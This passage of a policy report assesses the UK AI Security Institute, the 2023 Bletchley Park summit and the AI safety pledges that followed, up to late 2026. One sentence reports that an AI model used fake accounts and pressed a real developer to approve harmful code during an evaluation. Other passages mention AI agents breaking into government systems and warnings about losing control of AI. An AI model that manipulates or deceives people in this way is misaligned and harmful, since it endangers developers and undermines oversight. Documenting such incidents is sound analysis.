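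The AI Security Institute has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on hacking tasks. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which lets users strip out the safeguards. The institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Two models are limited evidence that the gap is shrinking, but even with the older gap, defenders may have less than a year to prepare between a dangerous skill appearing in a closed model with safeguards and a similar skill becoming free to download.

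Besides weapons and hacking, the institute studies how AI models persuade people. In a study that Science published in December 2025, researchers from the institute and several universities measured how far conversations with 19 AI models moved the opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it which tactics to use made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The participants had agreed to sit through a conversation, which most voters would not do, so the effect on a real election could be far smaller. Still, few universities could afford an experiment of this size, and a company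 would have had little reason to publish it.

### Who gives the institute credit

Ministers praise the institute. Narayan called it "a brilliant part of the British state", but this is weak evidence because Narayan is responsible for AI policy and had just worked to restore the institute's access. Praise from Prime Minister Andy Burnham is better evidence. In a parliamentary hearing transcribed by the Labour MP Byrne (2026) in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham called the institute "a global asset" and credited Rishi Sunak with founding it. Burnham leads the Labour Party and Sunak led the Conservatives, and politicians seldom volunteer credit to their opponents. However, Burnham also had a reason to praise the institute, because he was about to quote its advice.

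The 2025 blog posts are more persuasive than general praise would be because they describe weaknesses that government testing found in the companies' models. The companies benefit less from describing those weaknesses than from telling customers that a government has tested their models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who wrote in a personal capacity, are the most favourable outside analysts. They call the institute "highly effective" and its founding a bet that looks shrewder by the day. Their case for its effectiveness rests mainly on the vulnerabilities, the spread of its testing tools and its recruitment of technical talent into government for less than companies pay. For these claims, they link to pages from the department, the institute and the Civil Service Commission, all of which had a part in the work. They judge the bet shrewd because of the news in 2026, including calls for a pause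 and AI agents breaking into government systems. That news is evidence of the founders' foresight, regardless of the institute's results.

Some of the independent evidence is less favourable. In October 2026 the parliamentary magazine *The House* published Taylor's article *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), and asked in the headline whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

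### Complaints from 2024 to 2026

The earliest complaint was that companies were not keeping their word. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley Park summit, Politico reported that among the leading companies only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to access before release. By November 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with the institute to test their most advanced models, and it had run joint tests with its American counterpart. The early reports therefore described a slow start more than a failed system, but they also showed that companies gave the institute access when it suited them.

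The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, argued more broadly in 2024 that testing a model on its own reveals little about the harm it may do once a hospital or an employer has built it into a product. It wanted the UK institute to become one part of a wider system of regulation, with legal powers to obtain models and information about them. The UK institute's leaders conceded much of this, since they too refused to call any model safe. The demand for legal powers has held up better than the demand for a broader remit. A hundred specialists cannot study every use of AI in the economy, and existing regulators know hospitals and workplaces better. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the technical staff, though they want the UK institute to take on a different extra job, helping British firms that test AI systems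 to become trusted suppliers.

In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit, telling it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the reduced focus on bias, which already affects people judged by automated systems. Others worried that the focus on security would displace work on the risk of people losing control of AI altogether, the danger that had led Sunak to found the institute.

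The technology secretary, Kyle, tried to reassure Parliament on that second worry. His *Letter AI Security Institute* said that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government could not safely ignore this. A written statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) added that the institute would test both open and closed models, wherever they came from. Later events support these assurances. The institute published its persuasion study ten months after the change of name, and in November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister about loss of control. The change of name seems to have ended the institute's work on fairness and little else. But it does show how easily ministers can redirect a body that is not defined in law.

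Members of Parliament have found the institute hard to reach. On 7 September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to its director, Henry de Zoete, asking to arrange a meeting urgently. The committee had first asked in July and had waited almost two months for confirmation. This is a small matter beside the others, but the institute needs more parliamentary scrutiny than most organisations because it keeps most of its results secret.

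Testing has also put outsiders at risk. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 pressed a real software developer to approve harmful code during an evaluation by the institute.

### The loss of access in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 without first giving it to the institute. Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that the company had never before left the British testers out of its pre-release evaluations. Anthropic's announcement said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to expand access. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham about it in the House of Commons, and Burnham acknowledged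 that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Politico published a fuller explanation two weeks later, on 24 September. It reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and both companies declined to comment.

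The official also said that this had been American policy for every new frontier model. If so, earlier American reviews had left the British testers time to do their own testing before release, because Anthropic had always included them until Mythos 5.1. It is unclear from Stan's account whether Anthropic withheld that model because of the request or for other reasons. Either way, the White House had strong leverage. Bloomberg reported that earlier in the year the American government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

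The timing made the request more damaging. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. The institute could presumably test these models later, as any customer could, but that would be too late to get a flaw fixed before the public encountered it, which is the main point of pre-deployment testing.

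On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. American developers could again give the institute early access to their models without coming into conflict with the administration, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026) adds in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that it followed private lobbying by Narayan. The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest models, after work with the developers and the American government.

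The Telegraph's report came 17 days after Politico's, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri use that figure. The gap was longer for Anthropic's models, at least 32 days counting from the first reports about Mythos 5.1. By the institute's timetable, 17 days is enough for a full round of light tests, and 32 is enough for a standard round as well. Companies now release important models every few weeks, so an interruption of that length can cover several launches.

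The episode is at least as much a sign of weakness as of strength. British ministers cared enough about the institute to lobby for it, and they won within weeks, but they had to ask. Another administration, or the same one if it became less accommodating, could make the same request again, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

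### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, the institute's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter about where AI was heading, and the government published it the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI might eventually build better AI without human involvement. They concluded that, unless something changed, AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it, but added that they "remain highly uncertain". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also said that current safety methods had "significant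 limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

Burnham read two passages to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and set out four principles for international talks. People must keep control of AI at every level. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the companies. Governments should aim for the greatest benefit to the public. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes to reach an agreement there.

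This is close to what Sunak's government wanted when it created the institute. Specialists inside the state examined the technology, formed a view and told the prime minister, who acted on it within a day. Burnham told the committee that his intervention also came out of talks with other leaders and with the AI companies, some of whose people had asked governments to step in. The letter therefore probably strengthened a decision he was already moving towards. So far it has led to a speech and a set of principles, and whether it counts as a result depends on what the G20 agrees in 2027.

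### Why the institute still has no legal powers

The institute's dependence on goodwill seems to result partly from how quickly it was founded. A bill with powers to demand models would have taken much longer than 192 days and given the companies something to fight. Voluntary access then became the norm, because once the companies were cooperating, a law seemed less urgent and ministers had reason to fear that threatening one would damage the relationship.

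But Sunak did not want a law on AI at the time, however quickly it could be passed. In the October 2023 speech announcing the institute, he said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", called this a point of principle, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. On that view, the institute came first because its findings would show whether a law was needed. With another year, the government would probably have set up much the same institute.

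Later events support the same conclusion. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised to legislate on the most powerful models, and by November it planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. Ilott and Leung welcomed this as a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for their work. Two years later the institute still had no power to compel anyone. After the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a parliamentary letter asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether it was considering new legal requirements. In October 2026 Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the measures announced that day concerned the protection of essential services and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Ministers were considering a cyber security bill for those measures, and chose not to use it to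 give the institute legal powers, although it was suitable.

The institute opened without legal powers because it was set up quickly. It still has none three years later because two governments, one of them openly in favour of a law, put other priorities first. At most, the fast start made it easier for them to delay.

In the same speech Narayan compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but these laws had achieved little because the state had nobody able to enforce them. The comparison is apt, though the order is reversed, since Britain now has more than a hundred people who can inspect AI models but no law that entitles them to do so.

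It is less clear that a law would have helped in September 2026. Britain could make early access a condition of selling a model in the country, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so the rule would not have applied. A British law also could not have overridden an American ban on sharing a model with foreigners. A legal power would protect the institute best against a company that no longer wanted to be tested. Against the American government, the institute would still depend on a minister making a good case to a receptive White House, as it did in October.

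## What did the Bletchley Park summit achieve, and what did its short preparation cost?

On 1 and 2 November 2023, about 150 ministers, company heads, academics and campaigners met at Bletchley Park. The governments there, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They also backed a scientific report, which experts were still updating in 2026, and planned further summits. None of these agreements was binding. Critics objected to the guest list and the agenda, but most of their complaints concern choices that Rishi Sunak's government made on purpose and would probably have made even with another six months to prepare.

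### Five months of notice, eight weeks of talks

Sunak announced the summit in the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* on 7 June 2023, 147 days before it opened. Officials cited the previous week's warning from dozens of AI experts and promised that countries and companies would "agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks".

Two months later, on 10 August, Sunak named two representatives to organise the summit, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur who had helped design the Taskforce. The law firm Akin's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) listed what was still undecided that day: the date, the guest list, the concrete result that ministers wanted, China's role, and even who in government was in charge. Many people doubted that the summit would happen on time.

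Black and Clifford began formal talks with other countries and AI companies in the week of 4 September, when the UK government published five objectives. These were a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for working on them internationally, safety measures for individual organisations, areas for joint research on testing and standards, and a demonstration of how safe AI could do good. They were less demanding than the promise in June, because participants could meet most of them by talking.

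The organisers had 58 days to negotiate with nearly 30 governments. Clifford recalls in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* that he worked on the summit for only ten weeks, followed by a two-week handover. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, he said on the first day that the results were "remarkable" for the ten weeks since the announcement, though the summit had been announced in June, 21 weeks earlier. Twenty-one weeks is not especially short for a meeting of this kind, but eight weeks is unusually short for the formal talks. South Korea held the next summit 201 days after Bletchley and had a format to copy.

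Clifford attributes the summit's hurried preparation, like much of what Britain did in 2023, to Sunak's belief that there was "a limited window of time to act" and that a small country could move sooner than larger ones.

### The guest list and the dispute over China

Clifford announced in October that there would be about 100 guests, split roughly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. He said numbers were limited because Bletchley Park was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

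Inviting China caused the most trouble. Clifford says the government decided early that nobody would take an international discussion of AI seriously without China. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, defended the invitation on similar grounds in VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) noted that some of the loudest objections came from Sunak's own party. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* describes a letter that his predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote a week before the summit asking him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak refused. On 26 October, six days before the opening, the deputy prime minister confirmed that China had accepted, but LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reports that he would still only "wait and see" whether it came.

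The Chinese were easier to persuade than Conservatives. Clifford travelled to Beijing and found he was "pushing on an open door". At the Beijing Academy of AI, researchers presented a list of risks similar to the one Western safety researchers use, including AI systems that copy and improve themselves. More months of preparation might have spared the organisers a nervous final week, but the quarrel with Conservatives was about China, and Truss would have raised the same objection in the spring.

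### What the participants agreed

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or failures to keep the models under control. They gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. They also promised to study the risks together and build policies suited to their own circumstances. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties and does not require any government to pass a law.

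On the second day a smaller group, without China, issued the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The group consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It recognised that working together to test the next generation of models before and after release was important. Governments wrote that they "plan, depending on their circumstances", to pay for public testing. They also planned to share results where they could do so safely. The most specific task was for Britain's new institute to have its testing process ready for the models expected in 2024.

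British ministers described this in stronger terms than the text supports. They wrote in the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Cuéllar (2023) went further in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, writing that 28 governments, including China, Brazil, India and Indonesia, had jointly committed to such tests. None of those four had joined the statement. Cuéllar, who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the summit a major diplomatic achievement partly because of this mistake. He also had an interest in its success, because Carnegie's staff had advised the organisers. The developers had only promised to cooperate, and most of the leading companies were slow to do so.

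The third output was a review of the science. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, to lead it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the review to summarising existing research on the abilities and risks of frontier AI, with no new research or policy recommendations. Bengio would work with a group of academics, advised by a panel of experts from the countries represented at the summit. The review was closer to an ordinary project than anything else agreed at Bletchley, because it had a named leader, staff supplied by Britain and a requirement to publish before the next summit.

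South Korea and France agreed to host further summits, and participants put off their harder ideas until those meetings. Several had suggested turning voluntary commitments into law. Others had proposed that governments should test models during training, or presume some models dangerous until their developers proved them safe.

### The case that it succeeded

Before the summit, the Institute for Government, a British think tank, called it "a bold and risky political move". Afterwards its commentator Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, judged that Sunak had achieved his aims, "albeit narrow ones". Gill wrote that two weeks earlier the same results would have looked like the best anyone could plausibly expect. This is a fair standard for a meeting arranged so quickly, and Gill had no evident stake in the summit. But he too read the testing statement as an agreement by developers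 to submit their models.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that critics were comparing Bletchley with a better summit when the alternative was no summit at all. Britain had not beaten other bidders to host the summit, he wrote, so no other host was waiting with a more inclusive plan. He added that deadlines matter in bureaucracies, including those of large technology companies, because they force people to produce something.

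Martin makes the right comparison, though "nothing" overstates it. The G7, a group of rich democracies, was already drafting a code of conduct for AI developers, and the United Nations was appointing its own expert panel. Without Bletchley, governments would still have discussed AI that autumn, but probably not with China and the leading companies at the same meeting.

In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, praised the new testing institutes, Bengio's report and China's presence. He thought the most important achievement was probably the agreement that AI poses security risks. But he wrote that the summit had not settled which standards countries should share or who should oversee them, and that it was unclear who would settle these questions.

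Some observers doubted that even the agreement on risk meant much. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reports that the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China two weeks before the summit, where China's vice-minister insisted that every nation had the right to develop AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a military think tank, said that anyone who saw the two countries coming together on AI had missed the larger picture. Trager answered that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1968 to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, although their relations were also bad.

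### Would more time have answered the critics?

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and experts sent Sunak an open letter. The signatories included Amnesty International and trade union federations representing tens of millions of workers. They complained that Sunak had shut out the people AI affects most, that big technology companies dominated the event, and that the agenda focused on remote dangers while algorithms were already firing workers and profiling loan applicants (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*).

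The first complaint is partly about haste. Ministers published the objectives on 4 September, about a week after a single round table with civil society groups. The four official events for wider discussion took place between 11 and 25 October, the last a week before the summit opened. The government said the results would feed into its planning, but little planning remained by then. With three more months, it could have consulted people before fixing the objectives.

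Earlier consultation might not have changed the guest list. Clifford deliberately kept the numbers low, and the government invited several critics of the industry. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists as attendees the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which had also signed the open letter. The complaint is strongest for trade unions, whose members had the most direct experience of the harms in the letter. Ministers had decided that those harms should be addressed elsewhere, so they had little reason to invite the unions even with more time to prepare.

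In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction, officials said the meeting would concentrate on misuse and loss of control. They listed misinformation, discrimination and mass automation as real risks, but thought other international bodies and national governments could deal with them better. In UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* (2023), the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, defended the focus on the greatest potential risks. The government chose this focus deliberately and explained it publicly, so extra months of preparation would not have changed it.

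It may still have been a bad choice. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that researchers had spent a decade developing remedies for the harms of existing AI, and that the summit's narrow definition of safety in effect ignored their work. Martin admired the summit but gave a reason to take this objection seriously. He recalled that governments once worried about a "cyber 9/11" and put effort into a catastrophe that hardly materialised, while criminals exploited ordinary software flaws every day. The philosopher John Tasioulas, however, pointed out that the declaration stretches "safety" to cover human rights and much else. Its signatories do mention fairness, bias and privacy, but their plans for joint work mention only frontier AI.

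Companies' influence also had little to do with the short preparation time. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), 40 industry bodies attended, half of them American. Sunak did not want a law to compel testing, so he needed the companies' consent. IPPR warned in *UK’s global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history* (2023) that relying on self-regulation would let powerful companies "mark their own homework". Felipe Thomaz, who teaches marketing at Oxford, thought large companies had successfully lobbied to make government approval compulsory and so keep out small ones, but nothing agreed at Bletchley made it compulsory. There is better evidence for the worry that ministers were too deferential. After the summit Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage, which Gill, Martin and several of the Oxford academics thought odd or worse.

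Haste weakened Britain's negotiating position with the companies in one respect. Clifford knew AI well when he took the job but had what he called a "relatively narrow view" of what the government wanted. He had to learn that the same companies were also unhappy about an online safety bill then going through Parliament, and that every conversation about AI was part of a wider negotiation. He said a crash course would have helped.

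Others complained that the summit produced no rules. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* described a clear lack of steps towards regulation, and the Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* found "good optics, less substance". Carissa Véliz, another Oxford philosopher, said agreeing AI is risky "is no progress" and that she would call the event a success if it led to an adequate and binding international agreement. More time to prepare would probably not have produced one. Clifford says the organisers expected from the first day that the part of the agreement meant for the whole world would be "thin".

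Clifford doubted that a summit in May 2024 would have achieved as much, though he admitted he might be too pessimistic. He thinks China came to Bletchley partly because it felt far behind in AI, and that its confidence recovered within months. As an organiser, he has a reason to think the timing was right. Later events give his guess some support, though the most dramatic withdrawal was by the United States, not China.

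### The scientific report since 2023

Bengio met the first deadline with an interim report in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, he compares the project to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review climate research for the world's governments. The full version came out on 29 January 2025, almost fifteen months after Bletchley. By then his team had 96 experts, and Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) records that 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) had nominated them. The team published two short updates in the autumn of 2025 and a second full edition in February 2026, now under the name International AI Safety Report.

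In November 2023, Trager said the project would need to work faster than the IPCC, which takes several years over each assessment. It has done so, publishing two full editions in a little over two years. That is quick for a body backed by so many governments, and the updates suggest that the team thought even an annual report was too slow for AI. The report has also changed less since 2023 than any other part of the summit. It still reviews evidence and leaves policy to others, which limits what it can achieve but also gives governments little reason to fight over it.

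### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The summits continued too, but their focus changed with each host. Britain held the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit, and India the AI Impact Summit.

| Summit | Main text | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
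| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries and international bodies | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | More than 80 countries and international bodies | Signed | Signed |

The Seoul summit stayed closest to the original purpose. Britain co-hosted it, as the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* shows, and companies made new safety promises there. Ministers agreed to work on defining the point at which a model's risks become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready for the French summit. This was the most direct attempt to take up the harder ideas that participants had put off at Bletchley. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists China as a participant, but China did not sign the ministers' statement, which fits Clifford's suspicion that its willingness would fade.

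The Paris summit, the third in the series, produced no such thresholds. President Macron's government wanted to talk about investment, jobs, energy and access to AI, and invited far more people. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain, which had started the series, also refused, partly because safety had become a lower priority. Its government complained that the statement included too little about national security and how global governance would work in practice.

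The organisers in New Delhi focused on economic development and on spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. The United States and China both signed the declaration, which was voluntary, like all the others. It had roughly three times as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration but contained less about catastrophic risk. Governments can find it easier to agree to share a technology's benefits than to restrain the companies that build it.

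The later meetings also help to answer the critics of 2023, because they suggest that the host's preferences mattered more than preparation time. French and Indian officials chose to give more room to current harms and to people outside the industry, while Sunak's officials had wanted the opposite. The French and Indian officials also had more time, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely. But Seoul's organisers also had more time than Bletchley's, and they kept a similar focus.

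If Sunak had waited until the spring of 2025 to hold the first summit, he would have faced an American government that had just refused to sign a much vaguer text. It is harder to tell whether he could have got both the United States and China to sign in the summer of 2024. China's signatures in Paris and New Delhi suggest that the wording in Seoul may have deterred it more than its growing confidence did.

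### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Governments returned to AI safety on 9 November 2026, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

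The Paris Call closely resembles the Bletchley testing statement of 2023, but it lacks the United States, Google and Meta, which all took part in the earlier statement. Its promise to share warnings about incidents is new, while its promise about testing is hardly firmer than the one made three years earlier. Although Google did not sign, Google DeepMind was among the companies cleared in October 2026 to give Britain's institute early access to their models. Outside testing has lasted better than governments' attempts to write it into an international agreement.

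Two weeks after the Paris Call, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight. He gave governments twelve months, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). At Bletchley, only Bengio and his colleagues were given a deadline of that kind. The Bletchley summit deserves only a little of the credit for Guterres's request, because he had appointed his own advisers on AI governance before it began, and the AI incidents of 2026 gave him more pressing reasons to speak. The request also shows how little the summits had settled, since he was asking for roughly the shared oversight that Trager had found missing in 2023.

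## Did the quick statements and promises of 2023 last?

Most of the quick statements and promises of 2023 still formally exist, but the parts that could have stopped anyone from building a dangerous model have been withdrawn or never took effect. No company paused when the Future of Life Institute called for it in March 2023. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026. But laws in California, New York and the EU now require developers of the most powerful models to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, a more modest measure that Anthropic adopted voluntarily in 2023.

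| Action | Date | How fast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | 8 days after OpenAI released GPT-4 | No pause ever happened |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | 69 days after the pause letter | Still stands, but asks nothing specific of anyone |
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | 78 days after the vice-president met company heads | Never withdrawn, with no means of enforcement |
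| Anthropic's safety policy | 19 September 2023 | 60 days after the White House commitments | In force without the promise to pause |
| Executive order | 30 October 2023 | About seven months after an adviser showed Biden ChatGPT | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Eight months after Anthropic's policy | Twelve companies had safety frameworks by March 2026 |

### The pause letter

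The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Other signatories saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed by 31 March. Someone shared the letter online too early, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed, so the institute had to tighten its checks.

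The Future of Life Institute hoped that the companies would use a six-month pause to coordinate, and that the call for one would build political support for slower measures such as government oversight of large computing facilities. It did not think six months would be enough to make AI safe. When the six months were up, the institute admitted that the pause had "never materialized". After a year, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Anthony Aguirre is the institute's executive director and had organised the letter, so he had every reason to report a better result if there had been one.

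The letter had more effect in politics, and the most direct evidence is a reply published in April 2023 by twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the EU's AI Act. They disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its "core message" that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised to add rules for foundation models to the Act, and asked Biden and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to call a global summit. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, signed the reply even though, according to Fox News, he described the call for a pause as "unnecessarily alarmist".

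Legislators rarely say what influenced them, but these named the letter within four weeks. They also wrote that the public release of powerful AI had made them reconsider their work. By then ChatGPT had been out for nearly five months, and the Act had been under negotiation since 2021. The final Act contains rules for general-purpose models. The letter probably helped make those rules a higher priority, though the legislators might well have reached the same conclusion without it.

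Other claims about the letter rest only on the order of events. Aguirre lists Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the AI Act as events of the following year. They did follow the letter, but so did a great deal of news about chatbots, which could also have prompted them. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, which seems plausible but is hard to test. In the same article, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, argued that the signatories had lost credibility with the developers whose help they needed. "It hurts the cause," he said. Hoffman had a commercial interest in not pausing, but he was right that the developers did not cooperate.

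### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, took a different approach ten weeks later. It published a single sentence urging the world to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind could sign because the sentence did not ask them to do anything. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists those two, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, among the signatories, along with the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

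Their signatures made the statement useful to politicians. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that Rishi Sunak shared the statement online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". Eight days after the statement was published, his officials cited the experts' warning when they announced the Bletchley summit. Sunak (2023) read the statement aloud on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, while announcing the AI Safety Institute. He argued that "when so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of such risks, leaders have a responsibility to act. Von der Leyen (2023) also quoted the statement in a speech to the European Parliament on 13 September. She spoke of a "narrowing window of opportunity" and proposed an international scientific panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change.

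These are ministers' own words, so the link is better documented than anything the pause letter can offer outside Brussels. Still, the dates limit how much credit the statement deserves. Sunak's Downing Street meeting with the AI company heads took place on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The National (2023) quotes the joint statement from that meeting, which already listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. (He could have asked his visitors there about the extinction statement, as TIME reports, only if he had heard of it in advance.)

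The American evidence is weaker still, because the White House had changed its tone before the statement came out. Its new research plan, published a week earlier, called for work on "existential risk". The Center for AI Safety pointed out that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months before. In both countries, the statement seems to have given officials an authoritative sentence to quote in support of a concern some of them already had.

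The statement contained nothing that a later government could revoke or a company could break. Politicians' interest in its subject has risen and fallen. JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris in February 2025, and Andy Burnham was warning about loss of control in November 2026.

### The White House commitments and the executive order

On 4 May 2023 Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July, seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments, and eight more companies joined on 12 September. By comparison, the EU had been working on its AI Act for more than two years and had not finished.

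Officials hurried because they thought governments had reacted too late to social media. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, as drawing the lesson that "we've got to move fast". Officials also presented the companies' promises as a stopgap. The White House (2023) described them as steps to take "now" while it worked on regulation. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, the companies agreed to keep them until rules covering substantially the same issues took effect.

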